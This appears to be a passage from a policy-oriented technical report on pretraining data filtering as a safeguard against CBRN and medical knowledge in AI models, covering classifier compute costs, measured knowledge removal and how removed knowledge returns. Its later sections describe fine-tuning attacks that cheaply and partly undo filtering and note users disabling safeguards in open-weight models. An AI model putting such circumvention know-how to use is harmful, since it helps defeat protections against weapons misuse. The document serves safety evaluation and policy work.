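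The formula leaves out some of the compute. It assumes that the classifier reads only the document, but a general-purpose model must also read instructions and write an answer. To get labels from large models, Idahl and colleagues used instructions of about 14,000 tokens, while the average document in *Essential-Web v1.0* has about 1,000. Software can process the instructions once and reuse the result, but the model must write a new answer for each document. When Essential AI shortened the average answer from 791 tokens to 51, its classifier ran about ten times faster.

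### What filters have cost in practice

*Deep Ignorance* gives the most detailed breakdown of filtering compute. Its most compute-intensive pipeline, which uses the ModernBERT classifier in both stages of training, took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP used for training. The main text attributes the 0.83% to the classifier, but an appendix shows that it covers the whole pipeline. About two thirds of the filtering compute went to generating synthetic examples and collecting labels from a large language model. Scanning the training data took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.25% of training compute.

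The scan took so little compute because the blocklist kept most of the corpus from reaching the classifier. By the formula, running ModernBERT-Large over all 550 billion tokens would have taken about 1.4% as much compute as training. These percentages depend on how training compute is counted. The team measured what its training runs used, which came to 8.32 × N × D because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. With the standard estimate of 6 × N × D, the pipeline's share rises from 0.83% to 1.2%, which would put the same filter above a 1% minimum instead of below it.

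Filtering used about 18% as much chip time as training one model, though only 0.83% as many FLOP. The team's filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training took about 15,632. Even if the 1.5 days covered all the filtering work in the appendix, each chip averaged about 25 trillion operations a second, compared with 558 trillion during training. The chips were probably idle for much of the time, since the blocklist runs on ordinary processors and the classifier is small. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so counting FLOP understates the cost of filtering.

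The token classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used a lot of compute relative to the models in that study. Its final version is a pair of language models with 224 million parameters each. By the formula, running both over the training text of the study's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, takes about 8% as much compute as training that model. For the 830-billion-parameter model in the example, the figure would be about 0.02%.

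Published work on labelling very large corpora suggests how much compute filtering might take at the frontier. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that running a small classifier of educational quality over 15 trillion tokens of web text took 6,000 H100 hours. Essential AI's 500-million-parameter classifier labelled 24 trillion tokens in about 90,000 hours on AMD's MI300X, a rival to the H100. The largest propella model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 10.3 H100 hours per million documents. Labelling the 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* at that rate would take about 243,000 H100 hours.

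At the speed *Deep Ignorance* achieved in training, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 50 million H100 hours. The table's last column gives each job as a share of that figure, ignoring differences between chips.

| Source | Classifier | Text labelled | Chip-hours | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | small text-embedding model | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 | 0.01% |
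| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 0.5 billion parameters | 24 trillion tokens | 90,000 | 0.2% |
| Idahl and colleagues (projected) | 4 billion parameters | 24 trillion tokens | 243,000 | 0.5% |

These classifiers sort text by quality or subject, but a pathogen classifier of the same size would take about as much compute to run. The shares are even smaller when measured in FLOP. *Essential-Web v1.0* needed about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for its labels, roughly a fortieth of what a 1% minimum would require for the example run. A frontier developer could not reach the minimum with the methods in the table unless it used a much larger classifier or repeated the scan many times.

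### Whether more compute makes a better filter

Replacing the crudest tools with a small language model makes a large difference. Essential AI compared its labelling scheme with fastText, a classifier that uses very little compute and mostly counts words and short phrases. To find 98.5% of the pages from a set of trusted mathematics sites, fastText had to flag 47.9% of the web sample. The language model's labels found 98.0% of them while flagging only 0.5% of the sample. Of the pages about programming, fastText found a quarter and the language model about 95%. Essential AI describes its fastText classifiers as simple baselines that more work would improve, but a gap this wide would be hard to close.

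Beyond that point, classifier size matters less. The table compares smaller and larger classifiers within four studies. Three come from sources already discussed. The fourth, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), is an Anthropic test of filters for CBRN text. Scores are not comparable across rows because each study used its own measure.

| Source | Smaller classifier | Score | Larger classifier | Score |
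|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford (F1) | two models of 61 million parameters | 0.880 | two models of 224 million | 0.894 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* (agreement with two leading models) | 0.5 billion, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 32 billion, prompted | 0.74 |
| Idahl and colleagues (agreement with a leading model) | 0.6 billion | 0.729 | 4 billion | 0.779 |
| Chen and colleagues (F1) | small model, fine-tuned | 0.94 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.96 |

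In *Essential-Web v1.0*, using a model with 64 times as many parameters raised agreement by only 0.03 on a random sample of documents. The smaller model had been trained on the larger one's labels, a method that passes on most of a large model's labelling ability with little compute.

In Rathi and Radford's work, training methods mattered more than model size. Before they tried pairs of models, a single model of the same general type as ModernBERT-Large, with only 65 million parameters and trained on educational web text, did slightly better than ModernBERT-Large.

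A small gain in F1 may still be worth having. Rathi and Radford filtered the same corpus with each of their classifiers, set every threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. The more accurate classifiers produced better filters, which removed more medical ability for a given loss of other abilities. This result, together with their finding that filtering is most sensitive to errors when errors are rare, is the best evidence that spending more compute on a classifier can be worthwhile.

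In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, a filter that used more compute gave a worse result. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, from matching the names of dangerous substances to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. Sonnet scored highest but needed too much compute to read the whole corpus, so they scanned it with a small fine-tuned model. They then combined the small model with Sonnet in a two-step filter. Judging by the F1 scores, this should have helped, but the model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about CBRN weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data, and they settled on the small model alone. They suggest that real web pages differed from the synthetic documents they had used to test the classifiers, and that a short prompt may be a poor way to convey a subtle definition of harm.

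Extra computation did not remove more knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* either. The table below gives average scores on tests of biothreat proxy knowledge, where lower is better, and of general knowledge.

| Filter in both stages of training | Proxy knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The differences between the two filters are small and may be partly due to chance, but they are consistent with the design, in which the classifier could only restore documents.

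A developer might improve recall by skipping the blocklist and running the same classifier on every document. This would have used about 1.4% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but only about 0.016% for a developer training with 10^26 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens. A legal minimum might therefore help by removing the reason to save compute with a blocklist. The gain depends on how much dangerous text the blocklist misses.

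A developer can also use compute to make up for a poor filter at a later stage, by lowering the threshold and training a larger model on the remaining data. The extra compute goes to training, so it would raise the developer's costs without counting towards a filtering minimum. If the law defined that minimum as a share of training compute, the extra training would raise the minimum too.

### Where larger classifiers may be needed

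Most of this evidence concerns English text on well-defined subjects. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list extending filtering to other languages, to images and other media, and to larger models among the unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They also note that published descriptions of models often omit how much compute developers used for filtering, so developers may be using more than outsiders can tell.

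Filtering other languages as well as English means scanning more text and makes the filter harder to build. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, an English-language filter kept only 28% of the tokens in Common Crawl, so a filter for all languages would have to scan about three and a half times as much. It would also need examples of dangerous text in each language. The propella models support 57 languages, but the labels published so far cover English and 14 other European languages. A blocklist of English terms would catch little on a Chinese or Arabic page, so multilingual filtering probably needs a language model from the start.

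Larger models seem to have a greater advantage in making fine distinctions than broad ones. *Essential-Web v1.0* measured how well models agreed with two reference models about a document's subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For broad subjects such as science, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.92 and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.88. For narrow subjects such as algebra, the scores were 0.71 and 0.64. The larger model's advantage nearly doubled, although even its labels were unreliable for narrow subjects. Separating a method for enhancing a virus from a method for weakening one is more like identifying a narrow subject than a broad one. Larger models were not always better, however, since a 72-billion-parameter model did worse overall than the 32-billion-parameter one.

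Computer code is hard to filter for a similar reason. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined, and consider it an open question whether filtering can remove one and keep the other. A larger classifier might better judge what a program is for, but it cannot help when the same program serves both purposes, because the hard part is then deciding what to remove.

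It is easier to set a compute budget for filtering synthetic data, which language models write for other models to learn from. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the model that writes it, so a classifier a tenth as large can check the output with about a tenth of the compute used to produce it. *It's All Training* (2026) puts the compute used to produce one synthetic corpus at 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so checking it this way would have taken roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The check may still require a language model, because a rewritten passage can keep the dangerous content of the original without the words that a blocklist would match.

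The costs above exclude images, though the cost of filtering them can be calculated the same way once software has converted them into tokens. Photographs of laboratory equipment or scanned pages of a manual could contain information that a text filter would miss.

Larger models may also need stricter filters. Shilov and colleagues fear that larger models learn more from each example. If so, a level of recall that was good enough for one generation may be too low for the next. Casper and colleagues regard this as unsettled. The possibility is probably the best argument for a minimum that rises with training compute, because the required filter quality would then rise with model size.

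### The cost of testing a filter

A developer cannot tell from a classifier's score on labelled documents what a model will learn from the text that remains, as the Anthropic result illustrates. To find out, the developer has to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, and compare them. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of models trained from scratch. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

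Testing a filter by training models takes far more compute than scanning the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, training a single model took about 120 times as much compute as the entire filtering pipeline. Even tests on small models take a lot of compute. *MuRating* (2025), a study of quality filters for several languages, used models with 1.2 billion parameters, and each experiment took about 70 hours on 64 H100s. That is about 4,480 chip-hours, three quarters of what it took to run the FineWeb classifier over 15 trillion tokens.

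Developers also need many such tests, because most ideas for filters fail. The FineWeb team devised 16 new rules for removing poor web pages, tested them by training models on 28 billion tokens at a time, and kept three. Development can take more compute than production even when the aim is to create text instead of removing it. Of the 16,044 chip-hours that went into the corpus in *It's All Training*, only 6,145 produced the final version.

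There are few ways to test a filter with less compute. Reusing a half-trained model and filtering only the rest of its data weakens the filter's effect. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. A very small model takes little compute to train but may perform too poorly to be informative. In the same study, models below 1.8 billion parameters did so poorly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that their scores could not be used to tell whether a filter had worked. Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% on the weapons test, where guessing gives 25%, which left little room to tell a good filter from a mediocre one.

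As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. For a frontier model, that could mean repeating months of work, and the developer would be under strong commercial pressure not to do so. Developers therefore need to test filters before the full run, on models large enough to be informative and small enough to be affordable.

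For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a 1% minimum comes to 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the *Deep Ignorance* model about 32 times, or to train and compare 16 pairs of filtered and unfiltered models of that size. A developer would probably learn more from such comparisons than from using the same compute to replace a 4-billion-parameter classifier with a 25-billion-parameter one. Yet a rule that counted only the scanning of pretraining data would not count these comparisons toward the minimum.

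### Labels and definitions

Developers can use compute to produce labels, and at the frontier this takes a very small share of training compute. The synthetic examples and machine-made labels in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand times as much would still be less than 0.2% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. But adding more labels of the same kind soon stops helping. Essential AI fine-tuned its classifier on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents and found that 12 billion would have given similar agreement. Beyond that point, the classifier can improve only if the labels become more accurate or the definition becomes clearer.

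Accurate labels for the most dangerous subjects are hard to obtain, however much compute a developer uses. Chen and colleagues found no labelled collection of harmful and harmless CBRN documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one. The harmful documents were answers to a weapons-knowledge test, written by a version of the model without the usual refusals. The harmless ones were ordinary answers to chemistry and biology questions. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 therefore measure how well a classifier separates these two sets of answers. When they later checked samples of the real documents that the filter had flagged, they judged the flags correct. That is reassuring about precision, but checking only flagged documents could not reveal harmful ones that the filter had missed.

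The commercial models that labelled documents for Idahl and colleagues sometimes refused to process problematic ones, so people had to label some of those by hand. A filter for weapons knowledge would need many more such documents, and few people are qualified to judge them. People also had to define the categories in the propella labelling guide, which is about 8,000 words long and took the team roughly two weeks to revise after trial rounds. Those categories, such as writing quality and commercial bias, are much less contentious than the boundary between vaccine research and weapons research.

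Whether compute is the bottleneck thus depends on the developer and the task. It can be for a small developer, for anyone running a model with billions of parameters over hundreds of trillions of raw tokens, and above all for tests that require training. It is not the bottleneck for a frontier developer that wants to remove English text about pathogens. Such a developer already has enough compute for a better classifier than anyone has published, and would gain more from having a virologist spend a week correcting labels than from more compute.

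## How much knowledge filtering removes

Since 2025, several teams have trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them. Filtering removed between about a third and nearly all of the targeted knowledge, and much of that variation comes from how the teams tested the models.

### Biology in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* compared models of the same size, trained with the same settings on the same number of tokens. The filtered models were trained on some harmless text more than once to replace what the filter removed. Training lasted just long enough for the unfiltered model to reach 50% on WMDP-Bio, the test of biothreat proxy knowledge, so that any loss of knowledge from filtering could be measured.

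WMDP-Bio is easy to game. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing should give 25%, but always picking the longest answer gives 46%. Three large language models that saw only the options, without the questions, chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. The team therefore made two stricter versions:

- The robust version drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868.
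- The cloze version never shows the model the options. Software calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model cannot compare the answers or spot the odd one out.

The table gives the scores for the strong filter, which removed every document the blocklist flagged, and the weak filter, which added a classifier in the last stage of training. The last column shows how much of the score above chance (25%) filtering removed.

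| Version of WMDP-Bio | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Above-chance score lost (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46%, 42% |
| Robust | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47%, 51% |
| Cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | all, 84% |

Filtering removed about half of the model's knowledge as measured by the multiple-choice tests, and nearly all of it as measured by the cloze test. Sampling error on tests of this size is about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference.

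Some of the filtered models' remaining performance on the multiple-choice tests is probably test-taking skill. The team tried to improve on filtering by training models on proxy papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain errors. This often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the team suspects that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Still, recognising the right answer among four is a kind of knowledge, and someone choosing between laboratory methods could use it.

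The team tested whether the filtered models scored lower because the filter had also removed exam-style text, leaving them less used to the format. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten.

The overlap between the filter and the test is a more serious concern. The blocklist terms came from a collection of papers that was also a source for WMDP-Bio's questions, so the filter targeted the same material as the test and may have caught less of the dangerous knowledge that those papers leave out.

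### Anthropic's 33 per cent

Chen and colleagues report a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 33.7% and the model trained on filtered data scored 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering reduced the score above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is a drop of a third but only 2.9 percentage points.

Another way to read the scores is to assume that a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in every 100, and the filtered model about 8.

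The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points on each score. If those margins are standard errors, the true relative reduction is probably between 22% and 44%. The same calculation gives 42% and 46% for *Deep Ignorance* on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, near the top of that range and just above it. The two experiments are much closer on this common scale than in their headline results, which are a fall to the level of random guessing in *Deep Ignorance* and a fall of three points in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

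The 33% does not mean that the filtered model was a third less dangerous. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and Chen and colleagues describe its size only as "medium". A weapons project also depends on completing a series of steps, so losing four answers in a hundred might stop it or make no difference, depending on which four they are. The team chose the reported threshold from several it had plotted, which tends to make a result look better. It had also compared its classifiers on synthetic documents that answered WMDP questions, so the filter and the test overlap to some extent, as they do in *Deep Ignorance*.

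The experiment does show that a filter can reduce this kind of knowledge in a commercial developer's pretraining data without a measurable loss elsewhere.

### Medicine and the 7,000-fold slowdown

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the largest effect in this research. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text with the medicine filtered out. They measured each model's loss on medical articles. The smaller models were too weak for medical exams, so loss was the only measure that covered every size.

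The slowdown from filtering is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The second amount is estimated from a line fitted to the unfiltered models' results. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times when the filter removed whole documents and more than 7,000 times when it replaced individual medical tokens with blanks.

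The study increased the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means it does about as well as one with 22 million. No model in the main series is that small, and the largest used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to rely on extrapolating the trend line beyond the models used to fit it.

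Document filtering did so much worse because medicine turns up in all sorts of documents. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, but the document classifier flagged only 18%. At least 59% of documents therefore stayed in training with some medical tokens, usually only a few each. The document filter also removed non-medical text, which made up half of the tokens in the documents it flagged.

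Loss is an imperfect measure of capability, partly because it falls very slowly as compute rises, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. For example, if loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown 56% higher loss.

The other reason is that the test closely matched the intervention. The token filter never trains a model to predict words such as "catheter". Rathi and Radford built the test by using the same labelling method to remove the non-medical tokens from medical articles, which left the kind of word the filter had withheld. A model that has never had to produce a word will give it a tiny probability, however much it has learned about the subject from the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours their masking method, which is why they gave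 their largest models other tests.

Models trained with either token or document filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. The two methods therefore differed only slightly in exam results, despite a gap of more than 200-fold in compute. The difference was larger when the models had to write their own answers to common health questions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. Token filtering made them correct about a tenth as often, or a twentieth by another figure in the paper, while document filtering reduced correctness less.

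When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described food contaminated with the bacterium that causes it. The document-filtered model also attributed botulism to food but named the wrong microbes. A model trained with masked tokens attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

Developers may be able to do more during pretraining than filter data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also suppressed the subject by interleaving ordinary training with steps that raise the model's loss on unwanted text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

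### Why the effect grows with model size

Larger models in these studies lost more from filtering, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. The arithmetic is simple if both kinds of model follow a power law. Let the unfiltered loss on medical text be A × C^−α and the filtered loss be B × C^−β. Setting the two equal gives a slowdown of

(B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

This grows with compute whenever β is smaller than α. Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller, meaning that filtered models improved more slowly on the subject as they scaled up.

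Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model mostly learns general English from a virology paper, which it could learn just as well from text about cookery or law. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its improvement comes from facts found only in virology papers, and filtering those papers out should hold it back more. Their smallest experiment is consistent with this. They trained a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories, which share most of their language whether they are about aliens or deadlines. With three topics removed, the model still reached a loss on one of them that a model trained without filtering would reach with 65% of the compute, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times.

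In their larger experiments, with models of up to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues saw the effect grow in models that kept virology but lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Little other evidence published in 2026 covers filtering outside biology and medicine, and this result supports the idea that the effect is general.

Roland and colleagues' results provide less evidence about hacking. The cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers, while the general corpus kept ordinary code in every language except Lisp. A model trained without those papers could still learn from the code much of what an attacker needs. The study also measured only loss, not whether a filtered model was worse at finding or exploiting bugs. There is even less evidence on chemical weapons, because Chen and colleagues report a single score for harmful knowledge, with no separate figure for chemistry.

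### From small models to the frontier

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 3,000 times as much compute as one *Deep Ignorance* model. It uses about 30,000 times as much as the largest models of Roland and colleagues and about 250,000 times as much as those of Rathi and Radford, assuming the usual 20 training tokens per parameter. The trend towards stronger filtering would have to continue across that entire increase in compute.

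Even if the slowdown does keep growing, larger models won't necessarily know less about the forbidden subject. The filtered models still improved on it as they got bigger, only more slowly. Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, not on how far it lags behind an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Suppose document filtering produced the same 30-fold slowdown in a run of 10^26 FLOP. The model would then predict text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly 100 times the compute of the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. Bringing the frontier model down to that small model's level would take a slowdown of about 3,000-fold. Token filtering exceeded that figure in a small model, on the most favourable measure.

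The trend could also reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed or that someone supplied in a prompt. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

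None of these tests measured what a model could also work out for itself. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on no text about a toxin will not deduce how to make it, but a frontier model that is strong in organic chemistry might work out part of the method, as the chemists who first made the toxin did. This would weaken filtering more for knowledge that follows from general principles than for facts that somebody had to discover by experiment, such as which mutations let a virus spread through the air.

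Filtering could still help in that case. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, and each step it writes down gives a monitoring system another chance to catch it. The published evidence supports filtering as a strong intervention for models up to about 7 billion parameters. For larger models, there is enough evidence to guess the direction of the effect but almost no reliable evidence of its size.

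### What useful knowledge goes too

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost very little performance on broad tests. These were MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects; PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense; and LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage.

| General test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
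| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Small differences between these scores are weak evidence of a filter's effect. Elsewhere the paper gives a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, so the weak filter's apparent gain of seven points may be mostly noise. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU may be noise too.

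These tests would miss the losses that matter most. *Deep Ignorance* measured knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and left out the virology and medical genetics questions because they overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. This is a sensible way to separate the knowledge to be removed from the knowledge to be kept, but it means nobody measured how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to a virologist.

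WMDP-Bio contains questions that legitimate researchers need to answer. One asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is everyday knowledge in gene therapy. When a filtered model gets that question wrong, the experiment counts it as a gain in safety, even though the model has become less useful to gene therapists, because the score doesn't separate the two effects.

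As a filter becomes stricter, it first reduces a model's performance in subjects close to the filtered one. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, although they saw no significant loss at the threshold they chose. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences.

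Filtering out medical knowledge can also put ordinary users at risk. The filtered models still answered medical questions, and one said that Covid typically occurs below 21°C. A developer would want such a model to decline these questions, but it might recognise them poorly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model filtered by token replacement refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

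People who work on safeguards for frontier models have objected more generally that removing only the text that deals directly with chemical and biological weapons has little effect on what a model can do. They argue that removing enough to make the model useless to a weapons maker would take out so much biology and chemistry that the loss to science might outweigh the gain in safety.

The published results fit the first half of this argument fairly well. Anthropic's model gave about four fewer correct answers in a hundred after targeted filtering, while *Deep Ignorance* got larger effects by discarding more than 8% of its documents, most of them probably harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge, although it compares these with narrow behaviours, not narrow topics. The second half is harder to assess because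 it depends on how precise the broad filter was, what the developer replaced the removed text with, and whether the tests measured textbook knowledge or practical help. Without published experiments at that scale, outsiders cannot tell whether the drawbacks of broad filtering are inherent or came from doing it crudely.

Developers can replace the documents they remove with other scientific documents. *Deep Ignorance* did this with its weak filter, and the resulting model scored within 0.1 points of the unfiltered one on MMLU. Comparing the weak filter with the strong one does not isolate the effect of replacement, because the weak filter also removed fewer documents. Replacement can plausibly protect general biology knowledge, but it cannot restore a specialist literature that the developer deliberately left out.

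The other reply is to train separate models for separate users. Most people never need advanced virology, so the public could use a filtered model while vetted scientists used a fuller one. The developer could make the fuller model by training the filtered one further on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford infer that this could be done at a reasonable cost, because they found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. *Deep Ignorance* suggests an even simpler arrangement, in which trusted users get a filtered model connected to a database of the sensitive documents.

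Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" and says training two frontier models is prohibitively expensive. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues developed with Anthropic avoid that expense, since one training run covering four sensitive subjects gives 16 possible combinations of modules. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

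Separate access also depends on the developer keeping control of the fuller model. A company that sells access through its own servers can check who is asking, but one that publishes its model's weights must choose one level of knowledge for everyone who downloads them, including the virologist.

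## How removed knowledge returns

A model pretrained on filtered data can still acquire the missing knowledge from further training, documents a user supplies, its own reasoning, or text that another model wrote. Published experiments cover the first two routes fairly well but hardly cover the other two.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue its training on the material the developer removed. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make this harder to do. They also report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

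*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering withstood far more fine-tuning than earlier defences. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. The team fine-tuned its filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat proxy text, and reported that the models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' biothreat knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

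But 10,000 steps cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in chip time and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The estimate is plausible, since training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one modern chip.

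They describe the run as recovering the lost performance. If O'Brien's account is right, that overstates the result, because $50 bought only a partial recovery and nobody has published the price of a full one. The *Deep Ignorance* team also thinks that better attacks than its own probably exist.

The team's most compute-intensive filter used well over ten times as much compute as one of these attacks. The ratio could be much worse for the defender at the frontier. Fine-tuning a model with 830 billion parameters on the same text would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP and cost around $6,000. A 1% minimum for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would require 10^24 FLOP of filtering. No published result suggests that using more compute for filtering proportionally increases the compute an attack needs.

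The amount of text an attacker needs varies widely between studies. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a filtered model with 1 billion parameters on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about one three-thousandth of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. The unfiltered medical model had learned from educational web pages, so a little training on journal articles could help another model match it by teaching the style of such articles as well as their content. Answering questions about virology requires specific facts, which take more text to learn. Roland and colleagues ran only a mild durability test, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly if an attacker has substantially more data or compute.

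Filtering's advantage over other safeguards also depends on the kind of filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning, while undoing token replacement took 13 times as much. The tenfold advantage that *Deep Ignorance* reports therefore does not hold for filtering in general.

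Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method multiplied the number of tokens needed to restore the removed knowledge by about 20, but only to 2.09 million. Processing that many tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about half a minute on one H100, at the speed *Deep Ignorance* achieved in training.

### An experiment with protein models

Maiwald and colleagues published the most complete study of recovery in October 2026. It concerns protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. A protein language model trains by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and in the process it learns to judge which mutations a protein will tolerate. That helps people who design drugs, and it could help someone alter a virus.

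Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

To find out how well this works, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design from scratch. They used five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. They defined six categories of protein, each contained in the one before:

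- tier 0, all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms
- tier 1, all viral proteins
- tier 2, proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- tier 3, proteins from viruses that infect humans
- tier 4, proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- tier 5, proteins from influenza A

They trained models without tier 0, 1, 2 or 3, but at the largest size tried only the two broadest exclusions. They used the narrower categories for testing.

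Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins by an amount that grew with model size, but it changed the models' loss on non-viral proteins, measured in nats, by no more than 0.008. Another test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two improved equally. In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. This also showed a deficit on viral proteins that widened with size, reaching 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

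The average hides large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss in the largest model without tier 1. The unfiltered models predicted that family best, so filtering could worsen those predictions the most. Filtering hardly changed the accuracy of the mutation predictions for the influenza family. An inspector who looked only at the average score could wrongly conclude that the filter had made the model less useful for work on influenza.

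Broader filters raised the loss on viral proteins more, but not in proportion to how much data they removed. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest one tested, but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much.

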